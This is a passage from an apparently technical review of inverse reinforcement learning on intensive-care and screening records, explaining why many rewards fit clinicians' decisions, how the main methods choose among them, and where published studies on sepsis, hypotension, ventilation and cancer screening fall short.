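For a second patient, the high dose would raise the chance of survival by only 0.03, with the same extra risk of arrhythmia, and the clinician chooses the low dose. This requires 0.15*w* − 0.12 ≤ 0, so *w* is at most 0.8. Together, the two choices put the ratio of the survival weight to the arrhythmia weight between 2 and 4. Another choice would narrow this range only if the better dose depended on which weighting in the range was used. A third patient for whom one dose was better on both counts would therefore not narrow it.

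A small tolerance of ε = 0.01 for each decision widens the range considerably, so that *w* can lie between 0.61 and 0.87 and the ratio between about 1.6 and 6.5. The estimated effects of treatment matter just as much. If the high dose improved the first patient's survival by 0.03 instead of 0.06, the same choice would imply a ratio of at least 4. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists this sensitivity to the assumed dynamics and features among the main difficulties of IRL.

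### Why so many rewards fit

The example has only one unknown weight. In a full model, the set of consistent rewards is much larger and includes useless ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, and any reward becomes ε-consistent if it is scaled down enough. The relaxed condition is therefore meaningless unless the modeller fixes the scale. Prasad and colleagues do this by requiring the absolute weights to sum to 1, but this can make the set non-convex, because the average of *w* and −*w* is zero. The example avoids this problem by also fixing the sign of each weight.

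Arora and Doshi add that the best policy stays the same when a constant is added to the reward. In hospital data, however, a patient's course ends at death or discharge, so an extra point for every four-hour block would favour long stays unless the model keeps adding the point after the course ends.

If the reward can be any function of state and action, it can also simply encode the behaviour it is meant to explain. For example, a reward of 1 for the clinicians' usual treatment in each state and 0 for any other treatment makes usual practice optimal, whatever that practice is and whatever happens to patients.

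Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and define a new reward

*r′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Along a patient's course, the added terms are γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀), then γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), and so on. The intermediate potentials cancel and the final one is set to zero, so the terms sum to −Φ(*s*₀). The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. The ranking of policies and the expert's shortfall therefore do not change.

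Suppose that survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, there is no discounting, and Φ is 0.6 in shock and 0.9 when the patient is stable. Under the shaped reward, recovering from shock earns 0.3, surviving from the stable state earns a further 0.1, and dying from the stable state earns −0.9. A patient who starts in shock therefore collects 0.4 instead of 1 by surviving and −0.6 instead of 0 by dying, a reduction of 0.6 in both cases. The original reward seems to describe a clinician who cares only about survival, and the shaped reward one who values each improvement in physiology, but the two could not be distinguished using any record of optimal decisions. The log-odds reward of Lu and colleagues has the same form when there is no discounting, with Φ equal to minus the predicted log-odds of death. Their reward still affects the policy, because the potential at the end is the final prediction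 and not zero.

Shaping leaves one free number for every state. A reward with only a few features cannot express most of the resulting variations, so its reward set looks smaller because of the modeller's choice of features rather than any evidence in the records.

### How the main methods choose

IRL methods differ in how they handle the many rewards that can explain the same decisions. In the dosing example, suppose ten patients of each kind arrive, and clinicians give the high dose to seven of the first kind and four of the second. Besides these decisions, all the methods below need the features, and their standard forms also need the dynamics.

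| Method | Further input | Output | Survival weight divided by arrhythmia weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency inequalities (ε = 0) | Most common choice in each state | A set of rewards | 2 to 4 |
| Inverse linear programming, widest gap | Most common choice in each state | One reward | 4 |
| Inverse linear programming, nearest to a guess | The same, and a guess of equal weights | One reward | 2 |
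| Feature matching | Patients' courses | A mixture of policies | Not determined |
| Maximum entropy | Patients' courses | One reward and a policy with random choices | 3.0 |
| Bayesian IRL | Patients' courses, a prior and a noise level | A distribution over rewards | About 1.9 to 5.7 (95% of the probability) |

Inverse linear programming picks one member of the set. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. As Arora and Doshi explain, its method chooses among them by maximising the gap between the expert's action and the next-best one, summed over the states, while also favouring small rewards. In the example, the two gaps are 0.18*w* − 0.12 and 0.12 − 0.15*w*. Their sum is 0.03*w*, so the programme selects the largest allowed value, *w* = 0.8. If the records had contained only the first kind of patient,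 it would have selected *w* = 1 and given arrhythmias no weight. Chan and colleagues describe a version that picks the member closest to a prior guess. With equal weights as the guess, it selects *w* = 2/3, the opposite end of the range. The records fit every value in that range equally well.

Both versions need a single best action in each state, but clinicians often treat similar patients differently. If both doses count as the expert's choice for both kinds of patient, *w* must equal 2/3 for the first kind and 0.8 for the second, which is impossible because *w* has a single value. Chan and colleagues use the term data-driven inverse optimisation for methods that replace the requirement that every recorded choice be optimal with a penalty for poor fit. For instance, minimising the largest shortfall of any recorded choice gives *w* = 0.73, a ratio of about 2.7, with a largest shortfall of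 0.011.

Feature matching avoids choosing a reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a policy with nearly the same feature totals as the expert. If the absolute differences between the two lists of totals add up to at most ε, the two returns differ by at most ε for any weights between −1 and 1. The policy then performs about as well as the expert under the expert's true reward, even though nobody knows what that reward is. The projection form of the algorithm works as follows:

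1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Set *w* to the difference between μ_E and the closest match found so far.
3. Find the best policy for *w* and compute its totals.
4. Move the match to the point nearest μ_E on the line through the old match and the new totals, and return to step 2 until the gap is small.

The final match is generally an average of several policies' totals, so reproducing it requires drawing one of these policies at random for each patient. The weights give only the direction of the remaining gap. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward.

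Maximum-entropy IRL also matches features but assumes that the expert's choices are partly random. Many distributions over courses of treatment reproduce the expert's totals, and the method selects the one with the highest entropy, that is, the most random one. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Ziebart and colleagues with this approach and describes its result as the most non-committal reward consistent with the behaviour. If treatments fully determine what happens next, the probability of a course τ with feature totals *f*_τ is

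P(τ | *w*) = exp(*w* · *f*_τ)/*Z*(*w*),

where *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(*w* · *f*) over all possible courses. The average log-likelihood of the recorded courses and its gradient are

*L*(*w*) = *w* · μ_E − log *Z*(*w*),

∇*L*(*w*) = μ_E − μ_w,

where μ_w lists the totals that the model expects under *w*. If the recorded patients have more of a feature than the model expects, its weight goes up, and the fitting stops when the totals match.

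Patients' responses are uncertain, and this formula would treat a lucky outcome as something that the clinician had chosen. The causal version applies the randomness only to the choice of treatment:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *w* · φ(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*),

*V*(*s*) = log Σₐ exp *Q*(*s*, *a*),

π_w(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)).

The likelihood now uses the probabilities π_w of the recorded treatments. Its gradient, averaged over patients' random responses, is still the difference between the two lists of totals. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls this the most popular formulation of IRL.

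In the dosing example, each kind of patient gives one equation. Let *b* be the survival weight and *h* the arrhythmia weight, without fixing their sum. The log-odds of the high dose are 0.06*b* − 0.12*h* = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for the first kind and 0.03*b* − 0.12*h* = log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41 for the second. Solving these gives *b* ≈ 42 and *h* ≈ 14. Their ratio of 3 describes the trade-off, and their size describes how consistently clinicians follow it. A reward of zero implies that clinicians choose at random, so it fits the data only if they do. The data still cannot distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, because shaping lowers *Q* by the same amount for every treatment in a state and leaves the treatment probabilities unchanged.

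Bayesian IRL keeps a range of rewards and gives each a probability. The analyst starts with a prior distribution P(*r*) and updates it with every recorded decision:

P(*r* | records) ∝ P(*r*) × Π exp(κ*Q*\*(*s*, *a*; *r*))/Σₐ′ exp(κ*Q*\*(*s*, *a′*; *r*)),

where *Q*\* is the best return achievable after giving *a* in state *s*, and a larger κ means that the expert picks the better treatment more reliably. Arora and Doshi describe how Ramachandran and Amir explore this distribution with a random walk through the space of rewards, solving the MDP again for each candidate. The range in the table assumes a uniform prior on *w* and κ = 56, which is the sum of the two maximum-entropy weights. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, it would shrink to about 2.6 to 3.6. More patients do not help with potential shaping. Two rewards that differ only by a shaping term fit every record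 equally well, so the prior alone decides between them.

A distribution over rewards also shows where more evidence would help. Arora and Doshi describe an extension that asks the expert what to do in the states where the inferred rewards differ most from one another. Clinicians could answer such questions about hypothetical cases, without changing any patient's care.

### Estimating feature totals from records alone

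These methods repeatedly propose a reward, find the best policy for it and compare that policy with the expert's. A robotics researcher can make the comparison by running the policy and counting the features. Chadi and Mousannif, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, rule out running treatment policies this way because of the cost, the danger to patients and the ethical and legal barriers. Some methods don't require known dynamics, but they usually need other data that hospitals lack. For example, relative-entropy IRL needs treatment courses recorded under a second, non-expert policy.

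The clinicians' own totals are easy to estimate by adding up the discounted features for each patient and averaging over patients. In *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2020) point out that keeping the recorded courses and substituting another policy's treatments gives the wrong totals for that policy, because each recorded course followed from the treatments that the patient actually received. For a policy that withheld vasopressors, the totals would include blood pressures that vasopressors had produced. The importance sampling that Prasad and colleagues use avoids this error, but few patients contribute much to the estimate once a policy departs from the clinicians' practice.

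Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, train a neural network to estimate the totals. Their starting point is that the feature totals that follow a treatment, known as successor features, satisfy

μ^π(*s*, *a*) = φ(*s*, *a*) + γ E[μ^π(*s′*, *a′*)],

where *s′* is the next state and *a′* is the treatment that π gives there. For each recorded step, the network's target is the features at that step plus its own discounted estimate for the next state, with the next treatment taken from the candidate policy. One set of records can therefore serve for any policy. But if the policy prefers a dose that clinicians almost never gave in the next state, the network has to guess, and the error then distorts the next reward.

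Lee and colleagues therefore begin with a policy close to the clinicians' own. They train a second network to predict both the clinician's dose and the patient's next state, and use it as the first candidate policy. Its internal layers also supply the features. They compared the method with two older ones, based on least squares and on classification, in three standard control problems. It came close to the expert's performance with about a tenth of the data.

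They then applied it to 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 46 measurements per four-hour block and five levels of vasopressor dose. On held-out patients, the policy computed from the inferred reward matched the clinicians' dose level 79% of the time. The older methods reached 39% and 36%, although they started from the same policy, and random dosing reached 20%.

The starting policy alone matched 80% of the doses, so inferring a reward did not improve the agreement. The method did not converge without that starting policy. Lee and colleagues argue that the comparison misses their aim, which was to find a reward that reproduces clinicians' choices, not just to copy those choices. Their result does show that such a reward exists within their model. The 79% agreement is less impressive if patients rarely received vasopressors. In the AI Clinician's test units, patients received them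 17% of the time, so a policy that never gave them would have matched 83% of decisions. Lee and colleagues do not report this comparison for their own patients.

Bica and colleagues object that this method treats the current measurements as a complete description of the patient, although treatment generally depends on how the patient's condition has changed over time. They add that features taken from the inside of a neural network have no clinical meaning, and that the method needs a starting policy that is already close to the answer. In their alternative, counterfactual IRL, each feature is the expected value of a patient measurement after a given treatment:

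φ(*h*, *a*) = E[*Y*(*a*) | *h*],

where *h* is the patient's full history and *Y*(*a*) is what the next measurement would be if the patient received *a*. If the measurements are tumour volume and side effects, a larger weight on tumour volume indicates a clinician who treats more aggressively. Bica and colleagues do not claim that clinicians make such calculations, only that the weights summarise how they behave.

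A separate model estimates these outcomes from the records. It has to correct for clinicians choosing treatments in response to a patient's condition, which earlier treatments have already affected. The correction is valid only if the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and if every treatment had some chance of being given at every step. The model also predicts the patient's next history after any treatment, recorded or not, so the successor-feature recursion no longer depends on the steps clinicians took. The method can therefore start from an arbitrary policy. However, the method carries forward only the average predicted outcome. If a drug stabilises half the patients and makes the other half collapse, the recursion continues as if the patient were moderately ill, which describes neither group.

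In simulation, Bica and colleagues could compare the inferred weights with the true ones. They generated 10,000 courses from an expert with weights of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects, and repeated the inference ten times. Counterfactual IRL recovered these weights best. A version with an ordinary prediction model found the right order of importance, but its weights varied much more between runs. A version that ignored patients' histories failed to recover the weights. Across six combinations of weights and discount factors, the policies from counterfactual IRL matched between 73% and 90% of the expert's treatments, compared with 68% to 80% for the method of Lee and colleagues. The simulated expert's reward had exactly the form that counterfactual IRL assumes, so these results show how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

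Bica and colleagues also studied antibiotic decisions for 6,631 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III. The policy from counterfactual IRL agreed with clinicians 83.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative. The largest inferred weights were on temperature and white blood cell count. Nobody knows the clinicians' true weights, so agreement with their decisions is the only quantitative check on the inferred ones.

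Agreement between the learned policy and clinicians' decisions is a weak check on an inferred reward. Arora and Doshi note that two policies that differ in only one state can lead to very different results if that state is critical. They prefer to measure how much return the learned policy loses under the expert's true reward, which is possible only in simulations. In simulation, with the weights of −0.3 and −0.7, the expert's average return was −2.72, compared with −2.89 for counterfactual IRL and −3.56 for the method of Lee and colleagues. For real patients, a high rate of agreement cannot identify a single reward, because all rewards that lead to the same policy have the same rate.

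## What has been inferred from medical records, and where it goes wrong

Researchers have used IRL to study how clinicians treat low blood pressure and sepsis, take patients off ventilators and screen for cancer. Most of these studies check the result by counting how often the learned policy agrees with clinicians, or by estimating what would happen to patients treated according to it. One study also asked a doctor to judge the reward itself.

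### Hypotension

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, studied 16,502 adults from MIMIC-III in half-hour steps, with the usual five-by-five grid of doses. They used adversarial IRL, which trains a neural network to distinguish the clinicians' recorded decisions from those of a candidate policy. The policy earns more reward for decisions that the network misclassifies as the clinicians', and training alternates between the network and the policy. They predicted each patient's next state under the candidate policy from the next recorded states of similar patients who had received the same treatment.

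The method splits the learned reward into a potential-shaping term and a part that depends only on the patient's state. Intensivists had said in interviews that they think of a measurement as acceptable or concerning, not as a point on a continuous scale. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez therefore wrote the state part as a table, with a reward for each of the 243 combinations of low, medium and high ranges of blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, lactate and creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail). Training sets the boundaries between ranges. It also favours small rewards, which left only about 73 combinations with a reward large enough to matter.

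The table matched 64% of clinicians' decisions on held-out patients. An unrestricted neural network matched 71%, and the copying policy that both started from matched 74%. Most of the errors were at high doses.

A practising intensivist then reviewed the table. He accepted the high rewards for good blood pressure and urine output, which the drugs are meant to achieve, and the boundary for low urine output matched his own. The boundary for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it might mark a state to avoid, since a doctor may act at 55 to prevent 47. The rewards for heart rate, lactate and creatinine also matched his idea of better health, although the treatments do not target them directly. He objected to some intermediate rewards that penalised creatinine more than low blood pressure, because fluids and vasopressors can do little about creatinine. Srinivasan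 and Doshi-Velez suspect that these rewards are artefacts of an imperfect fit. The extreme rewards were consistent across repeated runs but the ranking of the intermediate ones was not, which supports this explanation.

Only one doctor took part in the review, and most doctors would agree that very low blood pressure is bad. The review also could not reveal a goal that the table cannot represent. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez give the example of a doctor who wants to raise blood pressure and keep the vasopressor dose low, but forgets to mention the second aim. A reward that depends only on those five measurements cannot include a penalty for the dose.

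### Ventilation and sedation

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) studied when clinicians take patients off a ventilator and how much propofol, a sedative, they give. They used 707 MIMIC-III admissions in which the patient spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator and the hospital stay ended successfully. They wrote the reward's seven terms by hand and used Bayesian IRL only to find the weights. The terms covered stable vital signs, abrupt changes in them, coming off the ventilator, staying off it, coming off it with poor oxygen measurements, time on the ventilator and having to go back on it.

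The largest inferred weights were 0.28 for time on the ventilator and 0.26 for stable vital signs, and the others lay between 0.02 and 0.18. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors prioritize these two aims. But the policy with the inferred weights matched 53.9% of decisions in the test admissions, and a policy with seven equal weights matched 53.5%. Three random weightings matched only 14% to 24%, so the records rule out some rewards but hardly distinguish the inferred one from equal weights. The meaning of the largest weight is also unclear, because the article calls that term a cost but its printed formula adds it. Since the weights cannot be negative, a larger weight in that formula would reward keeping a patient on the ventilator.

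The inferred policy matched 99.7% of the decisions about the ventilator and 54.2% of those about sedation. The ventilator figure is not very informative, because a rule that never put patients on or took them off a ventilator would also match more than 99% of the time. The test data average about 1,060 ten-minute steps per admission, and patients rarely go on or off a ventilator.

### Sepsis with the mini-tree model

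*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* combines Bayesian IRL with a "mini-tree" model that selects the measurements most closely related to death. In data from 14,012 MIMIC-III patients, the mini-tree selected the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood and the prothrombin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. IRL then assigned weights to these two and to measurements from existing sepsis criteria. The resulting reward reflects both which patients died and what clinicians tried to achieve.

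The best version combined the two new measurements with blood pressure and lactate, and had an estimated mortality of 11.3%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians. Estimated mortality was 17.2% with blood pressure and lactate alone, and 14.7% with the two new measurements alone. These figures come from an off-policy estimate of each policy's return, which the study converted to mortality using a curve of how many patients died at each level of return under clinicians' care. That curve may not hold for a new policy. Under clinicians, a high return often means that the patient was less ill to begin with, so raising the return by changing the treatment may not prevent as many deaths as the curve implies. The learned policies also gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians did, and the records cannot reliably evaluate policies that differ so much from clinicians' practice.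 The article does not list the inferred weights, so a clinician could not review them as the intensivist reviewed the hypotension table.

### Cancer screening

In *Generating Reward Functions using IRL Towards Individualized Cancer Screening*, Petousis, Han and colleagues applied maximum-entropy IRL to 5,694 participants in an American trial of lung scans and to 4,131 series of mammograms from one university hospital. In their models, the patient's true state (no cancer, an uncertain or benign finding, or cancer) is hidden, and each scan updates the probability of each state. The possible actions are to continue routine screening or to intervene, for example with a biopsy. They inferred a reward for each state and one for each action, and multiplied the two.

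The breast model caught 97% to 100% of known cancers, as physicians did, and flagged fewer than 3% of patients without cancer. Petousis and colleagues warn that patients with low mammogram scores rarely have a biopsy, so the true number of missed cancers is probably higher. Between 2% and 5% of the interventions the lung model recommended were for people with cancer, about the same as for physicians. The model found more cancers than physicians did at the second screening and in the follow-up after the third, but fewer at the first and third screenings.

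The inferred rewards depend on how often patients enter each state, so cancer, the rarest state, gets the lowest reward. This result does not measure how much physicians want to avoid a missed cancer, although it looks sensible. A common harm would have received a higher reward by the same logic.

### Inferring a limit instead of a trade-off

Clinicians may refuse to exceed a certain dose whatever the benefit. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer such limits. It takes the reward *r* as known and assumes that the expert solves

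maximise E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ *c*ₜ] ≤ κ,

where the unknown *c* is the cost of a treatment and κ is the most cost that the expert allows. (Here a cost is a constraint and not a reward with the sign reversed.) In the maximum-entropy version, the probability of a course of treatment is proportional to exp(*R*), where *R* is its total reward, if the course respects the limit, and is zero otherwise. If some course would earn more reward than the recorded ones but clinicians never follow it, the method infers that a limit rules it out.

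Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, adapted this idea to hospital records:

1. They trained a model to imitate clinicians' treatments and predict patients' next states and rewards.
2. They asked the model for an unusually high return and treated the ten-step courses that it generated as violations.
3. They trained a cost function, which takes the patient's history into account, to be low for recorded courses and high for generated ones.
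4. They trained a policy to maximise the reward while keeping this cost within a limit.

Most of the risk is in step 2. A generated course of treatment counts as a violation because its predicted reward is higher than what clinicians achieved, so the method cannot distinguish a dangerous treatment from a better one. If the known reward leaves out a harm that clinicians weigh against benefits, the method will also misinterpret their restraint as a prohibition.

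Fang and colleagues tested the method on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They call a policy "safe" if it avoids very high vasopressor doses and sudden changes in dose. An earlier learned policy recommended more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for physicians, and changed the dose by more than that amount in 21%, compared with 2.5% for physicians. With the inferred cost, both of the learned policy's figures fell to zero.

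The new policy never recommended more than 0.11, although Fang and colleagues put typical doses at 0.1 to 0.2. Physicians sometimes gave seven times as much, so 0.11 cannot be a limit they follow. A version with a hand-written cost also avoided high doses, but only by never recommending the drug. These results show only what the policy recommends, and either too little or too much vasopressor may harm a patient in severe shock.

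The evidence on outcomes is weak. Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors and ranked them by how close their recorded doses were to the policy's. Among the closest half, 60.0% had survived, compared with 51.2% for the earlier policy. But the same algorithm without a cost term reached 58.9%, and the 1.1-point difference is smaller than the reported variation between random seeds. For vasopressors alone, the version that never gave the drug scored 59.9%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. As with the policy based on discharge summaries, part of the link with survival arises because less severely ill patients get lower doses.

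In off-policy evaluation, the constrained policy ranked best of ten under importance sampling but worst under a doubly robust estimate, which adds a model of the returns. It also had the largest reported error in vasopressor doses, 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy of giving none. Doses between 0 and 0.11 could not produce an error so much larger than doses of zero, so the reported dose range and errors must differ in scale, in patients or in the version of the policy.

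### Comparing care between groups of patients

If an inferred reward describes what clinicians try to achieve, differences in it between patient groups might reveal unequal care. In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose to learn a policy from one group of sepsis patients, apply it to another and measure how far its recommendations are from the care the second group received. The groups differ by sex, race, insurance or the treatment guideline in force. The researchers prepared records of 9,306 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the newer edition of the Boston database, and of 54,594 patients from a network of 12 hospitals in New England.

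Jeong and colleagues have so far reported only the first steps. A network trained to copy clinicians distinguished their dose levels fairly well (an area under the curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Plots of the raw doses showed that women tended to receive less vasopressor than men but similar amounts of fluid until late in treatment, and that treatment patterns differed between racial groups. They leave the comparison of policies to future work, so the study contains no finding about clinicians' intentions.

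A raw difference in doses between groups may come from differences in illness. The proposed comparison would be between patients with the same recorded measurements, so those measurements could not explain any remaining gap. That gap could come from bias, an unrecorded clinical reason, patients' wishes, or the groups attending different hospitals.

Clinicians with a single aim would treat two groups of patients differently if the groups responded differently to the drug, so different doses alone do not show different aims. Different best-fitting rewards are also weak evidence, because many rewards fit each group's records. For example, the decisions for one group might be consistent with survival counting 2 to 4 times as much as avoiding an arrhythmia, and those for the other group with 3 to 6 times. A ratio of 3.5 would then explain both. The ranges would be evidence of different aims only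 if they did not overlap and the model of patients' responses was right for both groups.

### Information missing from the record

Doctors see and hear things that nobody enters in a database. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. In it, treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose correctly, but the database omits blood pressure. All the patients look the same in the data, so ordinary IRL infers that B is better and treats the doctors' choice of A, in 25% of cases, as a mistake.

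A hypothetical example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose 70% of patients with low blood pressure and 90% of the others survive with the right treatment, and the wrong one lowers survival by 10 percentage points. The records show 70% survival on A and 90% on B. An analyst would expect giving everyone B to raise overall survival from 85% to 90%, but it would actually lower it to 82.5%. The doctors would also seem to fall 5 percentage points short of the best policy, although they made no mistakes.

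Benac and colleagues ask instead how much information must be missing if the doctors were nearly optimal. They first fit an ordinary reward *r*(*x*, *a*) to the recorded measurements *x*. They then freeze it and give each patient *n* a personal adjustment:

*r*ₙ(*x*, *a*) = *r*(*x*, *a*) + Σₖ *K*(*x*, *m*ₖ) *z*ₙ(*k*, *a*).

Each *m*ₖ is a reference point among the possible measurements, and *K* is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance from it. An adjustment can therefore favour one treatment in a particular clinical situation without changing the reward elsewhere. The method searches for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded treatments appear optimal, and the average sum of their absolute values measures how much may be missing.

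In a version of the example with a single decision, the ordinary reward favours B by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. Suppose the model must give a probability of 0.9 to the treatment each patient received, which requires an advantage of about 2.2. Patients on B need an adjustment of 1.1, and patients on A need 3.3 because the adjustment must first cancel B's advantage. The average adjustment is about 1.6. If only 10% of patients had low blood pressure, the average would be about 0.4, and if the database included blood pressure, no adjustment would be necessary.

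Benac and colleagues tested the method by hiding information on purpose, in simulated chemotherapy decisions and in real hypotension decisions from MIMIC-IV.

| Information given to the model | Decisions matched by ordinary IRL | Decisions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy: all but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy: two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
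| Chemotherapy: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Hypotension: 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Hypotension: weakly predictive variables and time | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Hypotension: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments were larger when more useful information was missing, and adding variables that barely predict treatment hardly changed them. Their sizes can be compared within each task but not between tasks, because the two tasks differ in the number of treatments and decisions. The high match rates do not measure predictive accuracy, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to that patient's own treatments.

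The method assumes that clinicians are nearly optimal and cannot test that assumption. If doctors in the example had picked A at random for a quarter of patients, the records would be identical and the result would still be about 1.6. The 5.63 for hypotension is therefore the amount of information that would have to be missing if the clinicians were nearly optimal. Benac and colleagues suggest improving the data or using methods designed for hidden information when the value is large. The missing information may also be in the record but not in the model's state. Fang and colleagues found that physicians gave different vasopressor doses to patients in the same state because the patients' earlier courses differed. A model that includes the patient's history can use those differences.

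### Clinicians who make mistakes or disagree

*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* summarises IRL's assumptions about clinicians' decisions: that they are optimal or nearly so, that they reflect a coherent reward, and that the records cover enough of them. The first assumption fails when clinicians make mistakes, and the second when they disagree with each other. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the "clinician policy" in their data is a mixture of decisions by many people.

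Mistakes are hard to exclude by learning only from good care, because good care is hard to identify. Yu and colleagues classed test admissions as expert if the patient went on the ventilator once and passed the breathing trials before coming off it. The policy based on their inferred reward matched 44.5% of sedative doses in this group, but 63.4% in patients who had to go back on the ventilator, whose care they regarded as non-expert. Yu and colleagues argue that experts' rewards are harder to infer. Another explanation is that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of decisions, since very ill patients can fail breathing trials under excellent care. Selecting only patients who did well has the same problem.

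Disagreement between doctors can lead to wrong inferences about their values even if each doctor is consistent. In the dosing example from the previous section, a doctor who values survival ten times as much as avoiding an arrhythmia gives the first kind of patient the high dose, and one who values them equally gives the same kind of patient the low dose. Treating their records as those of a single faultless expert implies that the expert values survival exactly twice as much as avoiding an arrhythmia, which neither doctor does.

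Benac and colleagues point to methods that infer a separate reward for each group of decision-makers, and to others that model mistaken beliefs or imperfect planning. These methods fit the data more flexibly, so they can also wrongly attribute the effects of missing information to differences in values. Knowing which doctor made each decision would help distinguish the two. If every doctor gives treatment A to about a quarter of similar patients, the likely explanation is hidden information or inconsistency. If a quarter of doctors always give A, they probably disagree with the rest, provided that all the doctors see the same kinds of patients. The 19 situations in which Zhang and colleagues found clinicians treating similar patients differently would be a good place to check for these patterns.

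### Protocols and shortages that look like preferences

A hospital short of intensive-care beds may take patients off ventilators early. IRL would then infer that its doctors strongly prefer shorter ventilation, when they were only freeing beds. Yu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they first tried feature matching, which never converged. They attributed the failure to reward features that depend on length of stay and the number of intubations, which reflect bed shortages and doctors' habits as well as the patient's condition.

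They then used Bayesian IRL, which compares individual decisions instead of totals over a stay. This solved the computational problem, but a shortage still affects each decision and can therefore distort the weights. Their reward also used thresholds from a Philadelphia hospital's guidelines, while the patients were in Boston. If the Boston doctors followed other thresholds, the inferred weights would also reflect that difference.

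A better remedy is to include the circumstances in the model. The state can include the number of free beds, and the list of actions can leave out treatments that were unavailable or forbidden. If nobody recorded the rule, inverse constrained reinforcement learning could in principle infer it as a limit and separate it from the reward, although the sepsis results show how far an inferred limit can be from actual practice. Changes over time provide a further test, and Jeong and colleagues plan to compare care before and after new sepsis guidelines. If the inferred reward shifts abruptly when a guideline appears, it probably includes the guideline's effect, since doctors' values are unlikely to change overnight.

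### How wide the reward set must be

The reward set should include every reward under which clinicians' decisions were reasonable, given what they may have known and were allowed to do. This set can be very wide. In the dosing example, if clinicians chose optimally, the two recorded choices put the ratio of the survival weight to the arrhythmia weight between 2 and 4. In the example with missing blood pressure, perfect doctors appeared to fall short of optimal by 0.05. Allowing the same shortfall for both dosing choices widens the range to anything above 0.64, so survival could count for less than avoiding an arrhythmia, or arrhythmias could count for nothing.

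A single tolerance for all decisions is therefore too crude. If important information is likely to be missing only for the first kind of patient, the analyst can apply the tolerance of 0.05 to that choice alone, which gives a ratio between 0.64 and 4. If a protocol forbade the high dose for the second kind, the low dose is not evidence of a preference, and the analyst should drop that choice. The ratio can then be 2 or more.

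When groups disagree about rewards, the set should include each group's rewards instead of their average. Expected return is linear in the reward, so a policy's return under the average reward is at least as high as its lowest return under the separate rewards. The average can therefore hide that a policy does poorly by one group's values.

None of the studies above reports the full range of rewards that fits its records, so an analyst who wants that range has to work it out. The records alone will often leave it too wide to be useful, but clinicians can narrow it by answering direct questions. For example, if they agree that death is worse than an arrhythmia, the ratio must be above 1, even if the recorded decisions also fit lower values.

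## Choosing the policy with the best worst case over a set of rewards

An analyst with a set of plausible rewards still has to choose a single policy. The maximin policy is the one whose lowest expected return over the set is highest. If R is the reward set and J(π, *r*) is the expected return of policy π under reward *r*, it solves

max over π of min over *r* in R of J(π, *r*),

with known dynamics. Such a policy is safe only in the sense that its expected return is at least the solved value under every reward in the set.

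### A linear programme for a list of rewards

Suppose the set is a list of *K* rewards, such as one from each member of a panel of clinicians. The expected return is linear in the reward once the occupancy measure μ is fixed, so Grand-Clément writes the problem as a linear programme:

maximise *t*

subject to *t* ≤ Σ μ(*s*, *a*) × *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) for *i* = 1, …, *K*,

Σₐ μ(*s*, *a*) = *p*₀(*s*) + γ Σ P(*s* | *s′*, *a′*) μ(*s′*, *a′*) for every *s*,

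μ(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0 for every *s* and *a*.

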